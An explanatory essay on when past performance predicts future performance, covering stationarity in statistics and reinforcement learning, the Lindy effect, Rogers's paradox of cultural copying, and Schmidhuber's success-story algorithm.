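# Stationarity and track records: when past performance is evidence about future performance

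## What a track record assumes about the world

A track record is the dated sequence of an agent's past results, together with how they were scored and by whom. The agent can be a person, an institution or a computer program. People who use track records to choose doctors, fund managers and forecasters assume that the conditions behind the past results will last, or will at least change in ways they can allow for. Stationarity is the technical name for conditions that last.

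An adviser tells a farmer every evening whether the next day will be dry, and has been right on 80 of the past 100 evenings. If the adviser has a steady 80 per cent chance of being right each evening, whatever happened the evening before, the farmer should expect about 80 correct calls in the next 100, give or take eight. But the adviser could have the same record by only repeating what the readings of a nearby weather station imply. Suppose this worked on each of the first 60 evenings, and then the station's owner moved it behind a ridge, where the readings have nothing to do with the farm's weather. Because wet and dry days are equally common, the adviser has been right on 20 of the 40 evenings since. In that case, the farmer should expect only about 50 correct calls in the next 100.

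The total is little help in choosing between these two worlds, because a steady adviser has about a 10 per cent chance of scoring exactly 80 and an adviser who depends on the station has about a 12.5 per cent chance. The dates of the errors help much more. With the moved station, all 20 errors fall in the last 40 evenings, which would happen about once in four billion times if errors fell at random over the 100 evenings. But dates only reveal a change that has already happened. If the station moves tomorrow, the farmer's record will look spotless today even though the adviser is about to get worse. No record can rule this out, which is the old problem of induction, so anyone who relies on a record has to assume something about how the world changes, and different assumptions call for different evidence.

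### Two technical meanings

Statisticians treat a record as one run of a stochastic process, a collection of random quantities X(t), one for each time t. In the university lecture notes *TS 1*, Kedem (2021) calls such a process strictly stationary if a shift in time leaves all its joint distributions unchanged. This means that for any times t₁, …, tₙ and any shift h, the values at t₁, …, tₙ have the same joint distribution as the values at t₁ + h, …, tₙ + h. Because the distributions are joint, the definition covers both how often each value occurs and how values go together, such as how often one error follows another.

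Imperial College London's teaching page *Strict Stationarity* calls this condition too strict for day-to-day use. Wide-sense stationarity is weaker, requiring only that the mean and variance be constant and that the covariance between two values depend only on the lag between them. Every strictly stationary process with finite variance is also wide-sense stationary, but a wide-sense stationary process may not be strictly stationary. One of Kedem's examples is X(t) = sin(2παt) for t = 1, 2, 3, ..., where α is drawn once, uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The mean is always zero, the variance is always one half, and values at different times are uncorrelated, so the process is wide-sense stationary. It is not strictly stationary, because the pair (X(1), X(2)) always lies on one curve and the pair (X(2), X(3)) on a different one.

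If a correct call by the farmer's adviser scores 1 and an error scores 0, the steady adviser produces a strictly stationary series with a mean of 0.8. The series from the adviser with the weather station is not even wide-sense stationary, because its mean drops from 1 to 0.5 after the sixtieth evening.

Stationarity in these senses is neither sufficient nor necessary for good prediction. A series that takes one random value and keeps it forever is strictly stationary, but it lacks ergodicity, the property that one long history gives the same average as many parallel histories. Stationarity is not necessary because many changing processes are easy to forecast, as Shalizi points out in the notebook *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* (2011), where the first example is a periodic process. A seasonal series has different means in July and December, but the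 rule for what comes next, given the month, stays the same. Shalizi calls such processes conditionally stationary and suspects that conditional stationarity is all that forecasting requires.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it more numerical reward, stationarity is instead a property of the environment. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes an environment by two functions of the present state and the agent's action. One gives the probability of each next state, and the other gives the reward. The environment is stationary if neither function changes over time. In a stationary environment, a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions, has the same expected total reward in every episode. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary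 Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) writes this condition as J(π, i + 1) = J(π, i) for every policy π and every episode i, where J(π, i) is the expected total reward of π in episode i.

Statisticians use "stationary" to describe a series of results, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to describe the environment that produces them. For example, if a pupil sits equivalent exams every month and slowly improves, the environment is stationary but the series of scores is not, because its mean rises.

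There is a further complication, which I think people easily overlook when they argue about whether the world has changed.

Khetarpal and colleagues point out that adding the date to the description of the state turns any environment with date-dependent rewards and transitions into a fixed one. Similarly, the farmer's world never changed if its description includes the position of the weather station. The adviser is always right when the station is nearby and right half the time when it is behind the ridge. This rewriting is useful when one can observe the added variable and its values recur. Adding the date itself achieves nothing, because no date recurs. Chandak and colleagues raise the same difficulty about public health, where there is one long history and nobody can go back to sample another. Whether a world counts as stationary therefore depends partly on what the person judging the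 record can observe.

### Three working grades

No standard source sorts track records by how stable their conditions are, so the grades below are working definitions. In them, "reward" means any score an agent receives for what it does, whether money, accuracy, survival or a programmed signal.

| Grade of stationarity | The rule linking conduct to reward | Evidence to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | stays the same throughout the record and the period one wants to predict | the agent's whole lifetime of results |
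| Weak | changes, but slowly, rarely or with observable conditions, so that one can learn the change | results with their dates and conditions |
| Absent | changes with no regularity that one can rely on | heuristics and structural argument |

The labels can be confusing because many statisticians call strict stationarity "strong" and wide-sense stationarity "weak". Wide-sense stationarity requires a constant mean, so the record of an adviser whose accuracy falls by one percentage point a year doesn't qualify, though it can still be weakly stationary in the table's sense. The closest technical concept to the table's weak grade is what Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity, in which conditions change but the way they change is fixed.

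The right-hand column is a claim that the cases may qualify. Under strong stationarity, the rule never changes, so the rule behind a ten-year-old result is also the rule behind tomorrow's, and there is no reason to throw the old result away. An estimate of the steady adviser's accuracy has a typical error of four percentage points with 100 evenings of data, but eight with only the latest 25. The natural summary is the lifetime average, which is the total reward since the agent began divided by the time elapsed.

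Under weak stationarity, that same average can be useless as a forecast even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose the adviser is right on 90 per cent of summer evenings and 50 per cent of winter ones. A record of 75 summer evenings and 25 winter evenings will average 80 per cent, but a farmer facing 100 winter evenings should expect 50 correct calls. To see this, the farmer needs to know the season of each call, or its date if conditions drift and do not return.

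Recent data is not always more relevant than older data. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys programs whose internal parameters are fixed after training, so they can adapt only through the history of interaction they receive as input. Such a program has to work out which parts of its history still apply. The survey's test is whether the program makes better decisions under present conditions with an item than without it. An old item can pass if earlier conditions have returned, and a recent one can fail. Run and Ding also warn that an agent that recovers at once after every change can earn a similar average to one that collapses after each change but does well in between.

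Learning the pattern of change is harder than the weak grade may suggest. Khetarpal and colleagues report that methods which assume slow change, or stable stretches with occasional breaks, generally react to each change as it comes and don't try to learn how one state of affairs leads to the next. That is enough when the changes are small or rare, but it still requires a track record with dates.

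Without stationarity, even dated and conditioned data do not support a forecast. Shalizi imagines an adversary who lets the forecaster establish a trend and then reverses it, which is always possible without contradicting any earlier observation. Chandak and colleagues likewise accept that under arbitrary change it may be impossible to say anything informative about a policy's future performance. A heuristic, a simple rule that deliberately ignores some of the data, has an advantage here because it requires fewer estimates from past conditions that may not return. A structural argument is based on how the agent gets its results: what information it has, what it stands to gain from being right, and what limits its losses when it is wrong.

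This last pairing is the least secure of the three. If the only reason to trust a heuristic is that it used to work, it is relying on a track record and has the same problem as any other. A structural argument also assumes that something stays the same, if only the incentives or the mechanism it describes, but it can shift that assumption from the results to something that may be more durable.

### What changes, and what drives the change

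Suppose the adviser's score falls from 80 in one season to 60 in the next. The station may have moved, which is a change in the environment. The adviser may have grown careless or passed the work to an apprentice, which is a change in the agent. Or the farmer may have stopped counting days of light drizzle as dry, which changes the scoring rule but not the quality of the forecasts.

How useful the old results remain depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the scoring rule changed, a farmer who kept the forecasts and rainfall figures, and not just the totals, can rescore the whole record and lose very little, though an adviser who knew about the stricter rule might have made different forecasts. If the agent changed, the record still shows how hard the task is, but it describes the skill of somebody who no longer does the work. If the environment changed, the adviser may be as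 diligent as before and get worse results. The three grades of stationarity concern the environment and the scoring rule, which together link conduct to reward. Predicting future performance also requires knowing whether the agent is still the same, which is a separate question.

Reinforcement learning offers parallels. Khetarpal and colleagues discuss environments in which only the reward function changes, so an agent can keep what it has learned about everything else. Chandak and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can itself make results unstable even when the problem is stationary. Other agents also count as part of the environment. A single learner faces a stationary problem if they keep their policies constant, but if they are learning too, its rewards shift even though the physical world has stayed the same.

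Change can also be passive, happening whatever the agent does, or active, brought about by the agent's own conduct or success. The two often occur together. A robot's motors, for example, may corrode with time and also wear out faster under vigorous use. Khetarpal and colleagues think this mixed case best represents many real applications, but they find that a clear majority of experiments in their field assume passive change.

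Chandak and colleagues show the danger of that assumption with a toy robot that does one task a day. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running damages the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. Suppose each day of running cuts all later rewards by 1 per cent. On any given day, running still earns a quarter more than walking. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will therefore choose running every day, and by the 48th day the robot will have earned less in total than if it had always walked.

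The record of such a robot also misleads if the robot mostly ran. The reward available for walking then fell as well, and anyone who extends that falling line will wrongly predict a decline for a robot that only walks. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask what the policy under evaluation would have earned in each past episode, and how its earnings would have changed from one episode to the next if the agent had been following it all along. To answer, they assume higher-order stationarity, which means that a policy's expected performance tomorrow depends on its performance today and on what the agent does today, through a relation that does not change.

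### Good results and good decisions

An 80 per cent record describes the adviser's results but doesn't establish how well the adviser reasons, since careless reasoning can get lucky and careful reasoning can start from misleading evidence. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, have long disputed how closely good reasoning and good results go together. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described rationality there as "systematized winning". *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a reply on the same forum, grants that the slogan was a useful rebuke to people who performed the rituals of logic without noticing that these got in the way of their goals.

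In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman argues that the outcome of a decision can be evidence about whether the decision was a good one. The opposing view is that outcomes are irrelevant, because the decision-maker could not have known them, so judging by them seems unfair and a case of hindsight bias. In Bronfman's example, a fan studies the evidence about a basketball star, concludes that it favours his staying with his team, and then learns that he is leaving. Bronfman treats "it was rational to expect him to stay" as a hypothesis that makes predictions. Excellent reasoning deserves at least the deference we give to an expert, so on the assumption that excellent reasoning points to the star's staying, the fan should be more confident that he will stay. By the ordinary logic of confirmation, the star's departure is then some evidence that excellent reasoning did not point that way.

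A critic may object that good reasoning about the star uses facts about the star, not facts about reasoning. Bronfman replies with an imaginary drug that nearly always ruins people's reasoning about flowers but leaves them sure of themselves. Someone who learns they have taken it should lose confidence in their conclusions about flowers, even if they happened to reason perfectly. That seems right, and it is enough to make past results relevant.

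A single result is still weak evidence. Suppose the fan cannot tell whether excellent reasoning would have put the chance of staying at 60 per cent or 40 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely. The departure moves the odds from even to 3 to 2 in favour of the lower figure. Ten independent results of the same strength would move them to about 58 to 1. But we can multiply the odds this way only if all ten cases put the same method to the same kind of test, which is why stationarity matters to the dispute.

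*Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* argues that success in life at large is a slow and noisy signal, probably swamped by circumstances unrelated to how a person thinks. A trader replying to the essay recommended fields with quick feedback, such as poker. Quick feedback solves the problem of slowness, but it doesn't show whether a method that wins at poker will win at anything else.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) make that gap their main objection in *Winning isn't enough*. They argue that we should trust a heuristic for its past success only to the extent that we have reason to think the mechanisms behind that success are also at work in the new problem. Gut feeling may be a good guide to other people's character but a bad guide to share prices, and a rough knowledge of psychology is enough to explain why. Past success alone can't supply that reason, because we could also ask whether the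 past success of whatever process led us to believe in the mechanisms carries over to the new problem.

Suppose the farmer also has a neighbour who forecasts by looking at the sky and is right 70 times in every 100. After 100 evenings, the adviser with the weather station has been right 80 times and the neighbour 70, so a farmer who chooses by past results will keep the adviser. But over the next 100 evenings, with the station still behind the ridge, the neighbour should be right about 70 times and the adviser about 50.

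## Long survival as evidence: old institutions and inherited practices

The farmer could score the adviser and the neighbour every evening, but many institutions and customs leave no such scores, and people know only that they have lasted. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) asks whether we should expect a book that has been in print for three years to go out of print before one that has been in print for three hundred. Most people would expect the newer book to go first. Whether they are right depends on how the risk of going out of print changes over time.

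### The Lindy rule

The Lindy rule is that expected remaining life grows with age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers set in Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. The essayist Nassim Taleb developed the idea in 2012. He expects a book that has been in print for 40 years to stay in print for another 40, and if it survives ten more years, for another 50 after that.

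This exact proportionality holds if lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, under which very long lifetimes are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Let S(t) be the probability that something lasts longer than t years. In a Pareto distribution, S(t) = (m/t)^α for every t above m, where m is the shortest possible lifetime and a larger α makes long lifetimes rarer. The expected remaining life at age t is the area under S beyond t, divided by S(t):

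[∫ₜ^∞ (m/s)^α ds] / (m/t)^α = t/(α − 1), provided α is greater than 1.

With α = 2, expected remaining life equals age. With α = 3, it is half the age.

The reasoning also works in reverse. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signs of alien technology might last, adapts a proof by Iddo Eliazar that if expected remaining life is always proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law like this one. So anyone who applies the exact rule to books is making the strong claim that the lifetimes of all books follow such a law. The looser rule, that expected remaining life grows with age, assumes much less, because it holds whenever the risk of ending keeps falling as the thing gets older.

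With α = 2, a book that has been in print for 40 years has an expected 40 years left, but an even chance of going out of print within 17 years, because a few books that last for centuries pull the average up. The median remaining life equals the book's age only if α is 1, and then the average is infinite. Ord points out that the two versions of the rule, one for the average and one for the median, are therefore incompatible.

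### What age reveals about risk

Suppose we know that a library has a 2 per cent risk of closing each year and that this risk never changes. Its expected remaining life is 50 years on the day it opens, and if it is still open a century later, its expected remaining life is still 50 years. When the risk is known and constant, age does not help predict remaining life. The same is true of an atom of a radioactive isotope with a known half-life.

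Now suppose that the risk is constant but unknown. Some libraries are sturdy and others fragile, and we can't tell which kind this one is. A convenient way to describe the uncertainty is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, which gives each possible risk k a weight proportional to k^(a−1)e^(−bk). A library with risk k survives t years with probability e^(−kt). Multiplying the two gives k^(a−1)e^(−(b+t)k), which is another gamma distribution with the same shape and a rate of b + t. A blog post that shares Ord's title, *The Lindy Effect*, uses the same model. For any given k the expected remaining life is 1/k, and the average of 1/k over the new distribution is

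(b + t)/(a − 1), provided a is greater than 1.

With a = 2 and b = 10, a new library has an expected life of 10 years, and only one in 36 survives for 50 years. A library that does has an expected remaining life of (10 + 50)/(2 − 1) = 60 years. The average estimate of its risk has fallen from 0.2 a year to about 0.033, although nothing about the library has changed. Fragile libraries seldom last 50 years, so this one is probably not fragile.

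The formula only works if the risk in year 51 is the same as it was in years 1 to 50. Suppose the town stops funding the library at year 50 and its annual risk triples. The first 50 years are still evidence about the old risk, but expected remaining life drops from 60 years to 20. If the new risk is instead drawn independently from the original gamma distribution, expected remaining life is 10 years, the same as for a new library.

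Someone who hasn't heard about the funding will still say 60, and further survival won't correct the mistake. Each extra year adds one year to all three estimates, so the gap stays at 40 or 50 years for as long as the library is open. The farmer could discover that the weather station had moved by looking at when the adviser's errors occurred. A library that stays open produces no such errors, so evidence of the change has to come from elsewhere, such as its accounts or the closure of similar libraries.

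Gradual change weakens the looser rule less. Ord considers risks that grow as a power of age. The risk at age t is k·t^β, where β is known and k is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. Expected or median remaining life can still grow with age, because survival lowers our estimate of k faster than ageing raises the risk. If the risk grows exponentially, the effect disappears. It also fades if we are certain that the risk is at least some minimum. For example, if every library has at least a 1 per cent annual risk, no library has an expected remaining life of more than 100 years, however old it is.

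### Selection, performance and ageing

Old things are a selected group, which is an obvious objection to treating age as evidence, but the library example depends on that selection. Imagine 1,000 libraries with a 10 per cent annual risk of closing and 1,000 with a 1 per cent risk. After 50 years, about five of the first group and 605 of the second will still be open. Almost all the survivors are from the low-risk group, though no library's annual risk has fallen. Taleb described old things as growing stronger through the shocks they survive. Ord replies that this can happen, but that the Lindy rule is no evidence of it, because selection alone produces the same pattern.

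For predicting how long this library will last, then, selection is what makes age useful. It causes trouble when people ask something else. A founder who looks only at 50-year-old libraries will expect a new one to last far too long. A founder who copies their habits may be copying habits that the closed libraries had too. (Investors face a similar problem with fund databases that leave out closed funds.)

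An institution can survive for a long time without performing well. A town's only hospital may last for a century because nobody would let it close, even if its patients fare poorly. Its age is evidence that its results, funding or political support kept it open, but we can't tell from age alone which did.

Even as a forecast of survival, the rule can look more accurate in tests than it is. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post, applies it to the wooden carts in which bathers used to change at the beach. The earliest evidence of them is an engraving from 1735, and they had almost vanished by the early 1920s. In 1900, the equal-age version of the rule would have predicted another 165 years of use. That forecast was far off, but with α = 2 something of that age has about a one in five chance of ending within 20 years, so a single case like this is very weak evidence against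 the rule.

A more worrying problem is that the rule passes one kind of test however long things last. Anyone who repeats the equal-age forecast every year will guess too low during the first half of a thing's life and too high during the second. Ord shows that the forecast is therefore too high exactly as often as it is too low for any distribution of lifetimes, including human ones, even though it predicts ten more years for a ten-year-old and 80 more for an 80-year-old.

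The astrophysicist Richard Gott's tests have a similar weakness. Gott reasoned that if we come across something at a random moment in its life, its remaining life has a 95 per cent chance of being between 1/39 and 39 times its age. Of the 44 Broadway plays running when he published the argument in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted range. But for a play that has run for one year, that range is nine days to 39 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's method, objects that it ignores things we know, such as how soon the first reviews appear and how long a producer will support a show that loses money. Gott's method also gave Gott, then aged 46.3, a one in three chance of living past 139.

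Taleb excludes people from the rule because they are perishable. Ord thinks the rule's scope depends instead on how the risk of death changes with age. Human death rates rise exponentially in later life, which is too fast for the rule to hold. But many insects, frogs and grasses are perishable too, and their death rates fall over much of their lives, so those that survive early dangers have more expected life ahead of them than newborns do. To apply the rule to an institution, we need to know how quickly its risk of ending rises with age, and its survival so far is poor evidence about that.

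### When to copy the previous generation

A practice can outlast the people who follow it if others copy them. The anthropologist Robert Boyd gives an example in *Culture*. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have fed their families for at least 700 years. Inuit practices had a better record than anything the British brought. This record is better evidence of performance than a hospital's age, because the Inuit depended on these practices for food and would have noticed if one stopped working.

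But an old practice suits the conditions in which people developed it. In the 1980s, Boyd and his colleague Peter Richerson built mathematical models to study when relying on such practices makes sense. An animal can inherit a fixed behaviour genetically, copy others, or learn for itself, which takes effort. If the environment hardly ever changes, fixed behaviour does best because it takes no effort to acquire. If the environment changes very quickly, individual learning does best because the previous generation's behaviour is out of date. Copying does best at rates of change in between. In some of these models, animals act on their own evidence if it is clear and otherwise copy others.

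*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) uses a simpler model in which each animal either always copies or always learns for itself. The environment has two states, each with a different right behaviour. The right behaviour raises an animal's fitness by b and the wrong one lowers it by b. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but learning uses up a fraction c of the benefit, so they gain b(1 − c). Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation without this loss.

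What a copier gains depends on how many others are copying. If a share p of the population copies, the chance that a copier's behaviour goes back to an individual learner exactly τ generations ago is p^(τ−1)(1 − p), and the chance of no disturbance since then is (1 − u)^τ. After a disturbance, the copied behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, so it is worth nothing on average. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected gain of

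b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)).

If b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, individual learners gain 0.5. The first copier among them gains 0.9, so copying spreads. More copiers then imitate other copiers, whose information is older, and copiers gain less. When eight out of nine animals copy, copiers also gain 0.5, so copying stops spreading.

At that point the population is no better off than it was before copying existed, a result biologists call Rogers's paradox. Before copying, every animal did the right thing but gave up part of the gain to learn what it was. Now only 78 per cent do the right thing, and the population loses exactly as much through mistakes as it gains from having fewer animals learn for themselves. Slower change doesn't raise the average gain. If u falls to 0.01, about 99 per cent of the population will copy, and the average gain is still 0.5. If u is above 0.5, copying never gets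 started.

The paradox matters for anyone who relies on a track record at second hand. As copying spreads, the behaviour that copiers see around them becomes less reliable, even if the environment is as stable as before, because fewer animals are checking it against the environment. Rogers calculates that for 90 per cent of a population to copy while behaviour still matches the environment closely (a correlation of 0.9), the environment can change only once in 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

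### Replies to Rogers

Human culture does seem to have made people better off, and Rogers did not deny it. He concluded that the benefit must come from something his model left out, and listed candidates. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, nobody improves what they have copied, and nobody switches method when the available information is poor.

Most replies add one of these. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, describe work by Enquist and colleagues on "critical" social learners, which copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. This strategy does better than both of the pure ones. With the numbers above, if every animal is a critical learner and checking a copied behaviour takes nothing away from its gain, the previous generation's behaviour will be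 wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Only 5 per cent of animals then have to learn for themselves, and the average gain rises from 0.5 to 0.975. The assumption about checking is generous, but the average gain could fall well below 0.975 and still exceed 0.5.

In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) compared pure and conditional learners in a simulation where animals live on a grid and learn from their neighbors. According to Deffner and McElreath, pure copying could sometimes raise average fitness in this simulation, but it could also spread while lowering it. Copiers do well at the edges of their groups, where they meet individual learners, and this success can help copying spread to places where it does harm.

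Deffner and McElreath themselves added ages to Rogers's model, so that old and young live side by side. The paradox survived. Their model also gives a condition under which an older animal is a better one to copy, which brings back the question of what long survival shows. Suppose that animals with the right behaviour are more likely to survive each year. Old animals will then include more of those that got it right, unless the environment has changed since they learned. In a population that is roughly constant in size, older animals are better adapted than younger ones if

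q < 1 − u/(1 − σ),

where q is the chance that a young animal acquires the right behaviour, u is the chance in each year that the environment changes and makes all existing behaviour wrong, and σ is the yearly survival rate with the wrong behaviour divided by the rate with the right one.

If the wrong behaviour cuts yearly survival by a tenth, σ is 0.9. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of change, the old are better models as long as fewer than 90 per cent of the young have the right behaviour. With a 5 per cent chance the threshold is 50 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance the old are never better. Even when the old are better models, a preference for copying them may bring little benefit. In simulations of a stable environment without copying errors, almost everyone was already well adapted, and the preference evolved reliably only when some attempts at copying failed.

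### A test with 1,400 years of climate

All these models predict that people will rely less on tradition where conditions change more from one generation to the next. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested this outside the laboratory. They used temperatures reconstructed from evidence such as tree rings and ice cores. For each square of a world map, they calculated the average temperature in each of the seventy 20-year generations between the years 500 and 1900, and measured instability as the standard deviation of those seventy averages. They then matched the squares to the places where ethnic groups lived before industrialisation.

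In surveys, people whose ancestors came from less stable climates attached less importance to tradition. In countries with such ancestry, patterns of women's employment, polygamy and cousin marriage also persisted less. These differences could partly reflect the direct effects of climate on how people live, so Giuliano and Nunn also compared children of immigrants living in the same American cities. Those whose parents came from countries with less stable ancestral climates were less likely to marry within their ancestral group or to speak its language at home. Indigenous peoples of the United States and Canada with less stable ancestral climates also used their traditional languages less. For these groups, more detailed drought records let the researchers separate changes between generations from ordinary year-to-year variation.

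The pattern fits the prediction about when people copy. It doesn't resolve Rogers's paradox, because the study didn't measure whether groups that kept their traditions did better than groups that dropped them.

The calculations are also disputed. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the article's descriptions of its individual-level regressions with the computer code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction resolved some of them, but the others still affect a substantial portion of the observations. According to the 2026 paper's abstract, making the code match the text produces "a more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition. The check did not cover the comparisons between countries, but those are also where it is hardest to separate the effect of an unstable climate from the effects of other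 national differences.

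## Judging a learning program by its lifetime reward

A computer program that learns while it works can't go back and try a different strategy from the same starting point, just as nobody can rerun the history of a people to see whether they would have done better without a tradition. But the program can save its strategy before changing it, and return to the old one if the new one does worse.

*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a program that can change how it learns. It begins by picking instructions at random. Most of the instructions do arithmetic or act on the environment, but a few change the probabilities with which the program will pick later instructions, including the probability of making more such changes. A routine that the program cannot alter decides which changes to keep, based on the reward per unit of time since each change, including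 time spent on learning.

### Keeping only the changes that paid

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, call this routine the success-story algorithm. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t. Before each change, the program saves the parts of its strategy that it is about to overwrite. The routine also stores checkpoints, each of which records a time and the total reward up to that time. At an evaluation at time t, it does the following:

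1. Take the latest checkpoint, at time t′, and the one before it, at time t″. If there is no earlier checkpoint, t″ is the start of the program's life.
2. Compare the average reward since t′, which is [R(t) − R(t′)]/(t − t′), with the average since t″, which is [R(t) − R(t″)]/(t − t″).
3. If the average since t′ is higher, keep the changes, store a new checkpoint at t and carry on.
4. Otherwise, restore the strategy as it was at t′, delete that checkpoint and go back to step 1.

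If no checkpoints are left, the routine stores a new one and the program carries on. When the evaluation ends, the surviving checkpoints t₁, t₂, … satisfy

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

Suppose the program earns 1 point an hour for its first ten hours, then makes change A and earns 2 points an hour for the next ten. At hour 20, the average since A is 2 and the average since the start is 1.5, so the routine keeps A. The program then makes change B and earns 1.6 points an hour for ten more hours. At hour 30, the average since B is 1.6 but the average since A is 1.8, so the routine undoes B. It keeps A, because 1.8 is above the lifetime average of about 1.53.

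Change B beat the lifetime average but still failed, because it did worse than the stretch just before it. Step 2 in effect compares the latest stretch with the one before it. The average since t″ covers both the stretch from t″ to t′ and the stretch since t′, so the average since t′ is higher exactly when the rate of reward was higher in the later stretch. The surviving checkpoints divide the program's life into stretches, each with a higher rate of reward than the one before.

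The program can learn when to be evaluated, because one of its instructions ends a series of changes and allows them to be judged. A change that takes a long time to increase reward can be kept if the program delays the evaluation long enough, though the time spent waiting counts against the program.

In one of Schmidhuber's toy tasks, the program had to fill 30 variables with the right numbers and earned a point for each correct one. It averaged about 1.4 points a round when it couldn't change itself, and about 23.7 by the end of a million rounds when it could.

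The 1997 experiments are more informative because the tasks changed. Schmidhuber and colleagues used a maze with seven goals, each further from the start than the last. A search program had to find the first four goals, then the first five, and so on up to seven. Whenever it found a goal, it made the instructions that had worked more likely in later searches. The program needed about 1.82 million steps in total on its own and 873,000 with the success-story algorithm. By the end, it had accumulated 996 changes to its probabilities without the algorithm, while only 63 remained with it.

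Some of the discarded changes had once been useful. After finding the fifth goal, the search program favored the simplest route to it so strongly that it had trouble finding the sixth. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the recent changes, and the sixth goal became easier to find. What the program had learned earlier was still partly useful for the new task, so a program could gain by keeping some of what it had learned and dropping the rest.

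### Reward that falls or rises by itself

In the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski calls Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm progress because it assumes so little. Many learning methods rely on episodes, such as games of chess, in which nothing carries over from one to the next. Others rely on an ergodic environment, which eventually returns to the same states whatever the agent did earlier. The success-story algorithm needs only an environment that rewards good strategies reliably enough for them to survive the evaluations they schedule.

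That is still an assumption, and Demski gives a simple case where it fails. Subtracting the time t from the reward in any environment lowers every strategy's reward by the same amount at any given moment. The best strategy therefore stays the same, but the program can no longer learn it.

Suppose the starting strategy earns 10 points an hour, and at the end of hour 10 the program makes a change that permanently adds 15 points an hour. Now subtract 1 point in hour 1, 2 points in hour 2, and so on.

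| Time of evaluation | Average since the change | Lifetime average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of hour 20 | 9.5 | 7 | change kept |
| End of hour 40 | −0.5 | 0.75 | change undone |

In hour 41, the program will lose 31 points. If it had kept the change, it would have lost only 16.

A bigger improvement only postpones this. Suppose the program starts from b points an hour and improves its reward by g points an hour at time s. Its average reward is b − (s + 1)/2 before the change and b + g − (s + t + 1)/2 between the change and time t. The second average is higher only if g is greater than t/2, so the change cannot survive an evaluation at hour 2g or later, whenever the program made it. Later improvements can keep an earlier one in place for a while, because their rewards count towards its average too. But if every strategy earns between 0 and M points an hour before the deduction,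 no change can survive an evaluation after hour 2M.

Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that their algorithm makes little sense in some environments, including those where reward constantly decreases whatever the learner does. It can still work when rewards are negative. In another of their experiments, three programs chased one another, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for being caught. All three collected a lot of negative reward, but they lost less and less over time, which was enough for the algorithm to keep their improvements.

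By the working grades, the falling reward is an easy case of weak stationarity, since it changes by the same amount every hour. A plot of reward against time would show a steady decline with a jump of 15 points after hour 10. Demski notes that AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment, would have no trouble with this case. The success-story algorithm also records times, but it uses them only to calculate averages and cannot represent the possibility that reward would have fallen anyway.

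The algorithm can make the opposite error, keeping a harmful change, when reward is rising for other reasons. Suppose a program earns 10 points an hour, and the environment adds 1 point in hour 1, 2 points in hour 2, and so on. Over the first 20 hours, the program averages 20.5 points an hour. It then makes a change that lowers its reward by 5 points an hour. Over the next 20 hours it averages 35.5, so the algorithm keeps the change. Without the change, the average would have been 40.5. A shop might make the same mistake by crediting a new window display for a rise in sales caused by the town's growth.

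These mistakes can add up. If the program makes a change every 20 hours and each one lowers its reward by another 15 points an hour, its average still rises by 5 points from each stretch to the next, so every change passes. After ten changes, the program is earning 150 points an hour less than it would have with its original strategy.

Schmidhuber anticipated that some changes would look useful by accident. The program never has proof that a particular change caused a rise in reward, and a change that seemed useful may turn out to be "a fluke". He replied that truly useful changes will usually make up for the harmful ones, and that the program can always reverse a bad change with another. But in the example above there were no useful changes, and the algorithm would have approved the harmful ones for as long as the trend lasted.

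Schmidhuber gives a more persuasive answer to a critic who asks what happens if the task changes. The program can't distinguish a drop in reward caused by something outside it from one caused by the delayed effects of its own earlier actions. Without further information, he argues, it has no alternative but to keep the strategy with the best overall results.

If a strategy's effects are immediate, the program can alternate between the old and new strategies instead. In the falling environment, it could use the new strategy in odd hours and the old one in even hours. The new strategy would earn 16 points more than the old one in each pair of hours, which is close to the true gain of 15. But alternating would miss the benefits that Schmidhuber most wanted to capture, such as a change that makes later learning easier, because these would raise the reward in both odd and even hours. Separating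 delayed effects from an outside trend requires an assumption about at least one of them.

### One long history and many parallel ones

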